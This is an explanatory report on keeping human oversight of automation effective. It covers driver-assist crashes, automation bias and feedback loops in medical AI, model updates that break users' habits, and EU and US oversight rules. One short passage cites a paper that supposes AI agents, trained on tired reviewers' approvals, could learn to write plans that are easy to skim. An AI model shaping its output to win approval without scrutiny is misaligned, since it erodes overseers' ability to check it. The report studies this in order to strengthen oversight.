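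The San Antonio driver received his two warnings 21 seconds apart, so the third change would have taken effect 8 seconds before impact, when he was about 267 metres from the Honda. If the car had then lost about 2 mph every second, he would have had more time to look up. Even if he had done nothing, it would have hit the Honda at about 54 mph instead of 74.7, with roughly half the energy. Slowing twice as hard would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph.

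Before releasing the change, the carmaker should test the rule on recorded drives to see how often it would slow the car when drivers were only checking mirrors or junctions. It should also decide how hard a car can safely slow in fast traffic, and whether to switch on the hazard lights. Some drivers would find the new system irritating and stop using it, but this matters less because there isn't good evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

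## Keeping people competent as they and the system adapt to each other

Designers usually test a display or warning on people who are new to it. After some months, those people have learned when the system tends to be right, and they check it differently. Their decisions may become training data for the next version, which can make different mistakes from the ones they learned to catch. In this process, called co-adaptation, people change how they work with a system while its developers change the system in response to them.

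The mutual adaptation of people and the system can go well. A radiologist who learns that her software misses a certain kind of tumour will look harder for it, and a developer who hears about the problem may fix it. But people can guide this adaptation only if they keep their human agency, meaning the ability to understand, refuse and change the system's role. A hospital can lose that ability without deciding to, for example by letting so many radiologists go that it can't read its images without the software.

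### How drivers adapt

People can adapt within days. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports a pair of simulator studies in which 45 people drove the same city commute five times over 9 to 13 days with partial driving automation. For 22 of them, the car handled everything until the last drive. The other 23 got five requests per drive to take over, for example in heavy rain, with four seconds' warning.

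Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed without warning in both groups. It ignored a 10 km/h speed sign and a construction barrier beyond it. An attentive driver had almost six seconds to react.

| | No earlier takeover requests | Five requests per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
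| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Drivers' trust grew over the first few drives, before the failure. They looked away from the road about 20% of the time throughout, but single glances away seemed to get longer in the group without takeover requests. Three people crashed even though the car enforced both the five-second limit on looking away and Euro NCAP's stricter count of short glances.

Takeover requests seem to have kept drivers more prepared to act, perhaps because they gave drivers regular practice and reminded them that the car had limits. But the researchers ran the two studies months apart and did not assign people to them at random. The group with takeover requests also trusted the system less before its first drive, so some of the difference may have been there from the start.

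Some changes in behaviour may have little to do with automation. In the on-road study *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, drivers handled their phones more with each week they had the car, whether or not automation was on. They may have become comfortable in a new vehicle.

Less capable automation may keep drivers more alert and skilled. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* reports interviews with 103 Tesla drivers, some of whom described complacency and declining skills with standard Autopilot. The experimental FSD Beta made driving more stressful, but some drivers thought it had improved their ability to take over. These are drivers' own impressions, and a theme needed only five mentions to count as a main result.

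### How agreement can pass for accuracy

In medicine, people's decisions can feed directly into the software's training. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a system for labelling signs of diabetic eye disease, in which experts always start from the AI's proposed labels. Its developers acknowledge that experts may confirm a wrong label, but they have not yet studied how often this happens.

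Suppose an AI labels 1,000 images and gets 100 wrong. The developer treats the experts' final labels as correct when measuring the AI's accuracy and training its next version.

| | Experts fix 80 errors | Experts fix 20 errors |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy measured against the experts' labels | 92% | 98% |
| Wrong labels in the next training set | 20 | 80 |

When experts check the AI less, it looks better and its next version learns from worse data. The wrong labels do more damage than random errors would because they all repeat the AI's own mistakes. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues describe how, after enough updates, a model can end up predicting its own outputs instead of the patient's condition. They found that a variety of learning techniques could not cope with the problem.

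Experts can also leave gaps in the data. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) found that when AI offered suggestions to people with medical training who were labelling clinical notes, they made up for some of its errors but took less initiative.

Agreement figures from real services therefore need careful reading. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that 33 users of a system in Moscow agreed with it in 79.2% of 8,406 responses. The 1,745 disagreements are a good place to look for errors, but the agreements are weak evidence of accuracy unless somebody checks them against biopsies or later diagnoses.

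In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) expect a similar loop in AI agents, which carry out long tasks and ask people to approve some of the steps. A tired person quickly approves a plan that reads well. If developers train the agent on these approvals, it may learn to write plans that are easy to skim. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that this could happen but do not measure it.

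Good decisions can also distort the data used to retrain a system. If software warns that a patient is getting worse and a nurse prevents an emergency, the record shows a warning with no emergency after it. A new version trained on that record may rate similar patients as low-risk. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that removing outcomes the model may have influenced could help, but this may also remove the patients for whom the warnings mattered most.

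Another remedy is to keep the software from influencing a few randomly chosen cases. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) studied models that predict laboratory results so that doctors can skip unnecessary tests. Once a doctor skips a test, nobody learns whether the prediction was right. In simulations, adding some randomness to the alerts and reweighting the results recovered the model's true performance. Randomizing alerts is reasonable for a routine blood test, but few hospitals would randomly withhold a warning that a patient is about to collapse.

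Developers could also give more weight to approvals from clinicians whose patients do well, as *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes. The paper gives the example of a clinician who accepts 95% of recommendations without evaluating them, so her approvals contain almost no information. But until enough outcomes are known, the method can't identify her and gives her approvals as much weight as anyone else's.

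*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* found that a common measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones can be misleading when such a loop exists. The false alarm rate revealed the problem more reliably. Models that developers kept updating as data arrived were also more vulnerable than models retrained on all the data.

### When a better version makes the team worse

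In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will return to hospital. Over a year, she learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then improves its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients.

Suppose the old version of the AI is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, all of them younger, and the doctor catches 40 of those errors. The new version is wrong about only 20, all elderly, and she catches none because she has stopped checking its results for elderly patients. The AI makes 60% fewer errors, but the number she misses doubles from 10 to 20.

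Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what used to work:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

In the example, the old version got 950 patients right and the new one gets 930 of those right, so compatibility is 98%. Even with a high score, an update can be dangerous if its new errors are in cases people no longer check.

In a test of the idea, online workers judged whether 150 objects were defective, with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Workers gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also choose to have the correct answer worked out, which earned them nothing. Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average, so to make money they had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

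Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better if the new version introduced no new errors. When it introduced new errors, they did worse than they would have with the old version until they learned the new pattern of errors. Workers found out after every object whether they had been right. A radiologist who clears a woman with cancer may not find out for two years, so radiologists would learn a new pattern much more slowly.

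Averages can hide such changes in screening software. In the Norwegian comparison of two versions, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the number of interval cancers with the top score barely changed, from 90 to 89. But 24 cancers had lost that score and 23 others had gained it, so compatibility, the share of cancers that kept the top score, was only 73%. Both radiologists had originally read 20 of those 24 as normal, so a warning could have helped in those cases. For cancers found at screening, compatibility was 98%, with 11 losing the top score and 58 gaining it. The MASAI trial used the older version, so its results don't transfer automatically to the newer one.

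Developers can train a new version to avoid new errors:

training penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old version got right

With λ set to 1, a mistake on a case the old version got right counts double. In simulations, Bansal and colleagues found that developers could often gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

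Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to understand how or why an update changed a system's behaviour. If two hospitals separately update their copies of the same diagnostic system, a doctor who works at both may get different diagnoses for identical patients, and she can't assume the more recent version is right.

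Refusing all updates would not keep the system stable, because its surroundings also change. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* found that changes to X-ray equipment can affect the images that AI receives, and that services sometimes can't reverse the changes.

### Learning together in rail and air traffic control

Some researchers want to design systems in which people and AI learn from each other, which they call co-learning. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) worked with railway, air traffic and electricity organisations to identify possible uses. When a track is blocked, for example, an AI could suggest new train schedules, and a dispatcher could reject one based on information the system doesn't have. In air traffic control, an AI could predict when a supervisor should divide a busy block of airspace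 among more controllers.

These are still proposals. Supervisors currently divide airspace without an integrated decision-support system, and Mussi and colleagues acknowledge that real-world examples of co-learning are limited. The proposals also depend on the dispatcher judging well when to reject the AI's schedules, and a dispatcher who has accepted them for years may not.

Researchers have started testing AI agents that control air traffic. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) is about tests that involve people and follow a regulated assessment framework. Such a test can help show whether an agent is competent. To learn whether controllers stay competent while working alongside the agent, researchers would have to follow them for months and test them without it.

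### What organisations can do

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, a US hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Hospitals can find out whether these measures work only by testing their doctors without AI.

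Keeping people competent also requires deciding which skills they still need. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System, who once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen to 20 years later, Chehade says they don't need to, because better technology lets them handle many of those complications without open surgery. His experience is a good reason not to preserve every old skill, but a radiologist still needs to be able to read images unaided for as long as her hospital relies on her to catch the software's errors.

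An airline can tell its pilots when to switch off the automation and fly by hand, for instance on approaches in good weather and light traffic. The best support for such a policy comes from Haslbeck and Hörmann, who found that recent practice predicted how precisely pilots flew by hand. This is a correlation, and they did not compare airlines that require hand-flying with airlines that discourage it.

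**Scheduled work without AI.** Evidence from colonoscopy is mixed on whether scheduled work without AI preserves skill. Endoscopists in both the Polish and Japanese studies alternated between working with and without AI, but their unaided detection fell only in Poland. A proper test would also need a group that always used AI, which neither study had.

It seems sensible to have trainees learn a task before they get AI help with it, and the trial in which programmers learned less with an AI assistant supports this. In the small Polish study of trainee endoscopists, however, those who trained with AI later found more adenomas without it. This evidence doesn't justify a blanket ban on AI in training, but every trainee should pass a test without AI before supervising the software.

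**Feedback on missed errors.** Airport screeners are told immediately when they miss a planted weapon, and over four years they found more of them, though this may be partly because they learned to recognise the images. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* describes a similar scheme, PERFORMS, already used in UK breast screening centres, where radiologists read sets of 60 difficult cases at their usual workstations. A screening service could use such sets to show radiologists what they missed.

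**Protected review time.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between assisted and unassisted work, and an end to targets that reward output alone, but they report no trial of these measures. Some indirect evidence is encouraging. People in Parasuraman's flight simulator caught failures very efficiently when they had no other tasks, though this doesn't show how much review time a radiologist or an official needs.

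**Notice of model changes.** Research cited in *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) found that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that just telling them about an update can help repair trust after a failure. Restoring trust is a poor goal if the new version has new weaknesses, so a notice should include examples of cases it now gets wrong. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that each update also have a named person who approves it and a plan for reverting to the previous version. The paper offers this as guidance and does not test how it affects people's checking.

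### A one-year plan for a screening service

Suppose a breast-screening service has 12 radiologists and examines 40,000 women a year, with two radiologists reading each image. It wants to adopt the MASAI arrangement, in which a second radiologist reads only the images that the AI gives its top score of 10. The schedule and thresholds below are illustrative.

| Months | What the service does | What it measures |
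|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The AI scores every image, but the radiologists don't see the results | Unaided test; share of images with the top score on each X-ray machine |
| 3–4 | Radiologists see the AI's marks after recording their own rating, and two still read every image | First drill; errors that the AI's marks prevent and introduce |
| 5–8 | One radiologist reads images scored 1–9, and each radiologist works one day a fortnight without AI | Second unaided test and second drill in month 8 |
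| 9 | The service compares a new version with the old one on stored images, then installs it | Cancers that gain or lose the top score |
| 10–12 | Two radiologists read any image to which either version gives the top score | Third unaided test and third drill in month 12 |

The first two months matter because software may behave differently on local equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that researchers had to recalibrate the threshold of Google's mammography AI when they ran it at 12 British sites. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, setting a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

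Each unaided test contains 60 cases, of which 20 show cancer, so the 12 radiologists together have 240 chances to find a cancer. If they find 80% at the start, a later fall of more than about 7 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, as long as the tests are equally hard and the readings are independent. Twenty cancers are too few to judge one radiologist by, so the service should use individual results only for feedback. It should also count false alarms.

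The drills use old mammograms with cancers that the AI left unmarked. Each radiologist reads ten, so the team has 120 chances to catch a missed cancer. After the update, the service has to choose new cases that the new version misses, and match their difficulty to that of the old ones as closely as it can.

If the update in month 9 resembled the Norwegian one, about 28 cancers a year would gain a second reading and about 12 would lose one, counting both interval cancers and those found at screening. That is a net gain, but the radiologists should see examples of what the new version no longer flags. Running both versions for three months would add at most about 1,000 second readings, and cancers flagged only by the old version would still get a second reading while the radiologists learn.

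The service returns to two readers for every image if the team's unaided detection falls 10 points below its starting level, if its drill score falls by 20 points, or if the share of images with the top score changes sharply and nobody can explain why. The second reader works without the AI to keep the two readings independent. The service goes back to single reading only after two good tests in a row. If the new version of the AI caused the problem, the service also reinstalls the old one, and its contract with the supplier has to allow this.

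One year is too short to count interval cancers, so the service has to follow the women from month 12 until the end of the third year.

A screening service also needs enough radiologists to return to double reading when its own rule requires it. In the MASAI trial, AI reduced the reading workload by 44%. A service that cut its reading hours by the same amount would have to increase its remaining hours by about 79% to restore double reading. During the first year, it should keep its staff and use some of the time saved for tests, drills and work without AI.

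## Legal duties of oversight and who answers for failure

The screening service in that example tests its radiologists voluntarily. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, hospitals will have to appoint competent people to oversee such software, but it is less clear whether they will have to show that those people catch its errors. In the US, the agency that investigated the BlueCruise crashes can only recommend changes.

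### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, which use them in their work. A company that sells mammography software is a provider, and a hospital that uses it is a deployer. A woman who asks a chatbot about her own chest pain is neither, because the Act leaves out personal use.

Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025. It originally required organisations to do their best to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) weakened this duty in July, mainly to spare smaller companies. Organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A hospital that offers its radiologists a suitable course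 could probably comply even if some of them learn little from it.

Article 14 is more demanding but covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act defines broadly enough to include most over-reliance.

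The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and alert the authorities. The article does not mention time, which an overseer needs as much as training, although "support" could be read to include it.

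Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. A warning did not stop Skitka's students from following bad advice, and training did not stop the physicians in Qazi's trial. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object that the Act makes providers responsible for awareness, even though many causes of the bias lie in the workplace. A software company can't control how many images a hospital gives each radiologist. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to reflect research on how people work with AI, and to hold both providers and the organisations that use their systems accountable.

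### When the duties start, and for which systems

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The EU postponed most high-risk duties from August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Does Article 14 apply directly? | From |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patient triage, or safety software for managing road traffic | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, such as mammography software | Yes, but the European Commission may limit duties that overlap with device law | 2 August 2028 |
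| AI safety components in cars | No | When vehicle law adopts similar requirements |
| AI safety components in aircraft | No | When aviation law adopts similar requirements |

Cars and aircraft are exempt from most of the Act because other EU laws already govern them. *Annex I*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists those laws separately. The EU expects to add requirements like Article 14's to them "in due course", but the amending regulation sets no deadline for cars or aircraft. Software that drafts safety rules is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an agency using it would have only the weaker duty of AI literacy.

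Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider sold even one unit of a model before the start date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This could discourage a company from improving an old design, including the way it displays advice. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

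The rules for medical devices could still change. In December 2025, the Commission proposed exempting them from the Act's high-risk requirements, as the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains. Parliament and the member states rejected this in May 2026, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, but they allowed the Commission to limit certain duties, including those in Article 14, where device law protects patients at least as well. The Commission cannot limit the duties in Article 26, so hospitals would still have to appoint competent overseers. A revision of device law is also pending, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that Parliament would vote on it in December.

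### Rules for cars, aircraft and clinical software

Since July 2026, EU law has required every new car sold in the EU to have a system that warns distracted drivers. At 50 km/h or more, the system must respond when the driver looks towards a defined area, roughly the lower part of the cabin, for longer than 3.5 seconds. At lower speeds the limit is 6 seconds. BlueCruise allowed five seconds, so a system that met the EU rule could have warned the San Antonio driver sooner during his two earlier long looks at the screen. His last looks would not have triggered a warning, because none lasted more than 1.6 seconds. United Nations Regulation No. 171, which covers partial automation, separately requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged.

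The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further in distinguishing kinds of oversight. Its 2024 guidance sorts AI into systems that assist people, systems that work with people as a team, and more autonomous systems. The guidance covers the first two, as do the detailed standards for trustworthy AI that EASA proposed in November 2025. The 2026 amendments also increase the number of aviation rules in which the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements "into account". That is weaker than applying them, but aviation authorities approve safety-critical equipment before airlines use it, so they have a good opportunity to ask whether pilots can detect its errors.

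US policy on clinical software, by contrast, treats a doctor's ability to check advice as a reason to regulate the software less. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Mammography AI doesn't qualify because it analyses images, and neither does software that advises patients. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its policy for some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

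This exemption is reasonable for a tool that reminds a doctor of a published guideline, which she can look up, but harder to defend for one that helps with a difficult diagnosis, which she can't check as easily. The law depends on whether the doctor can review the basis for the advice, even if she never does.

### What the NTSB recommended

The NTSB investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it can't write safety rules for cars, order a recall or fine a carmaker. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, has those powers. After its BlueCruise investigation, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations to the Transportation Department, NHTSA and Ford in April and asked for replies within 90 days.

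| Recipient | What the NTSB recommended |
|---|---|
| Transportation Department | Guidelines for partial automation, including maximum speeds based on what each system can handle |
| NHTSA | Rules requiring crash notification, data recording, and driver monitoring that adds up short glances and can tell a phone from the road |
| Ford | The same improvements to driver monitoring, emergency braking that must be on whenever BlueCruise is, and tighter limits on speeding |

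These measures would shift some of the work from drivers to carmakers, which seems right because a carmaker can change every new car it builds. The NTSB also repeated a 2022 recommendation that all new cars detect drunk drivers, which is more relevant to the Philadelphia crash.

Ford said it would take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that one of the drivers was drunk, Shepardson reported for Reuters. NHTSA said it would review them and had three BlueCruise investigations open. Neither committed to a change. CarPro's *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* adds that Ford considers BlueCruise comparable to many rival systems. That may be true, but the NTSB asked for rules covering all manufacturers partly because the problem isn't confined to Ford.

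Past NTSB recommendations are a reason for caution about what new ones will achieve. In 2017, the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation and NHTSA to define what data automated cars should record, to use those definitions, and to collect crash reports and mileage. It has now closed all three recommendations as "unacceptable action" and replaced them. NHTSA's own investigations may matter more. According to CBT News' *NTSB to hold hearing on BlueCruise crashes*, NHTSA upgraded one in January 2025 to an engineering analysis, the stage from which it can seek a recall.

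### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies, many of which let an agency use an algorithm for sensitive decisions as long as a person has the final say or exercises real judgement.

He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, since experiments show that they accept wrong advice and also override good advice. He concludes that the requirement leaves the algorithm's flaws in place while making it look safe enough to use. Officials and vendors can then promote a flawed system by pointing to the person who supervises it, and blame that person when it fails. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, similarly complained that too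 many people think they can stop worrying about AI once a human looks it over.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the plan before the agency could go ahead. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends this approach as an improvement on the Act.

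Green's first step does not hold for every task. In the MASAI trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than two radiologists without it, and a legal assistant with no medical training found the doubtful references in the teen pregnancy notices. But his second step holds even if oversight sometimes works, as long as regulators grant permission because a reviewer exists, without checking whether the reviewer helps. The US exemption for clinical software has this weakness.

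His remedy could also make people wait years for a tool that would have helped them, because an agency would first have to prove that oversight works. A limited trial with close checking could provide that evidence without a long delay.

### The Uber crash and the moral crumple zone

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

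The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software repeatedly changed how it classified her, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for another second, because Uber had added a delay to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

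The operator had looked down repeatedly during the trip and looked up only about a second before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact, and named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

The NTSB also found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and done too little about complacency. Months before the crash, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras recorded the operators, but it rarely checked the footage. The NTSB listed these failures as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk.

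Criminal liability fell on the operator alone. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, which had settled with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this kind of outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can likewise absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and the company behind it. She developed the idea from earlier accidents, including Air France 447, in which public attention focused on the pilots' mistakes.

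The Tempe case only partly fits Elish's idea. Elish is mainly concerned with people who had little control over what happened, whereas this operator had working brakes and neglected her one task. It was reasonable to hold her responsible. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that usually drives itself, a job people are known to do badly, and had removed the colleague and the automatic braking that might have made up for her inattention. Punishing her did not correct those decisions.

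### What a named person adds

Removing responsibility from individuals would create problems. When many people contribute to a decision, each can plausibly say that somebody else was in charge. If a named official must sign a safety rule, that official has to be ready to explain it, and an injured patient knows whose decision to challenge. People may also pay closer attention if they expect to answer for the result.

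There is some evidence for this incentive. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) told some students they would have to justify their performance in a simulated flight task. Those accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. But in an earlier experiment by the same group with 25 professional pilots, telling pilots they were accountable made no clear difference, although those who felt more accountable made fewer errors.

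In both experiments, people could check the automation against reliable instruments. Holding people accountable can make them more likely to look at a gauge, but it can't help a nurse who has no way to recognise a misleading risk score. It may even make her defer to the software more, if doing so is easier to defend afterwards. It is therefore fair to hold people personally responsible only if they had the information, skill, time and authority to do better.

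The law can also hold several parties responsible at once. In August 2025, a Florida jury found a Tesla driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which the driver, who was using Autopilot, had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. In the EU, a new product liability directive explicitly covers software, including AI, and will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The AI Act's duties fall on organisations too, and the court order in the teen pregnancy case bound the health department rather than whichever employee had handled the references.

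### Having a reviewer and showing that review works

A law can require an organisation to have a reviewer, or to show that the review improves results. The organisation would need very different evidence to show it had met each duty.

| | Having a reviewer | Showing that review works |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Appointment, training record and power to overrule the software | Catch rate and wrongful rejection rate on cases with known answers |
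| Carmaker | Owner's manual, warnings and a driver monitoring system | Tests of whether drivers notice hazards the car misses, and crash rates with automation on and off |
| Health or transport agency | Name and signature of the official who approved the draft | Record of each source check, and the share of planted errors that reviewers found |
| After an update | Notice to users | New tests on cases the new version gets wrong |
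| Main weakness | The reviewer may approve everything | Test errors may be easier to catch than real ones |

Organisations don't always meet even the first standard. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show who holds the job, but not whether that person has the training or authority that Article 26 requires.

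The AI Act has elements of both duties. Article 26 mostly concerns the overseer's qualifications and support, which a hospital can document without testing anyone. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask a provider to demonstrate this with typical users. Whether regulators will ask probably depends on the standards and guidelines still to come.

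Such evidence can be simple. If a hospital's radiologists catch 75 of 100 known errors, the 95% range for their catch rate is roughly 67% to 83%. That result would satisfy a regulator who required at least 60%, provided the cases were realistic and the radiologists did not also reject many correct outputs. The hospital should also compare the results with the accuracy of the software alone. A small clinic could rely partly on the provider's tests. Drivers can't run such tests on themselves, so in transport the duty has to fall on the carmaker.

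Logs would have to be kept long enough to be available when a failure is discovered. Article 26 requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and at least six months. A cancer that a screening reader missed may not come to light for two years. A hospital that kept its logs for only six months would by then have deleted the evidence of what the software showed the reader, leaving her signature on the report as the main record of the decision.

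A duty to test could also backfire if lawyers or managers used the results against individual reviewers, because hospitals would then have a reason to choose easy cases. Regulators could reduce this risk by asking for team results and reserving individual scores for training, unless a reviewer had been reckless. They would also need to choose some of the test cases themselves.
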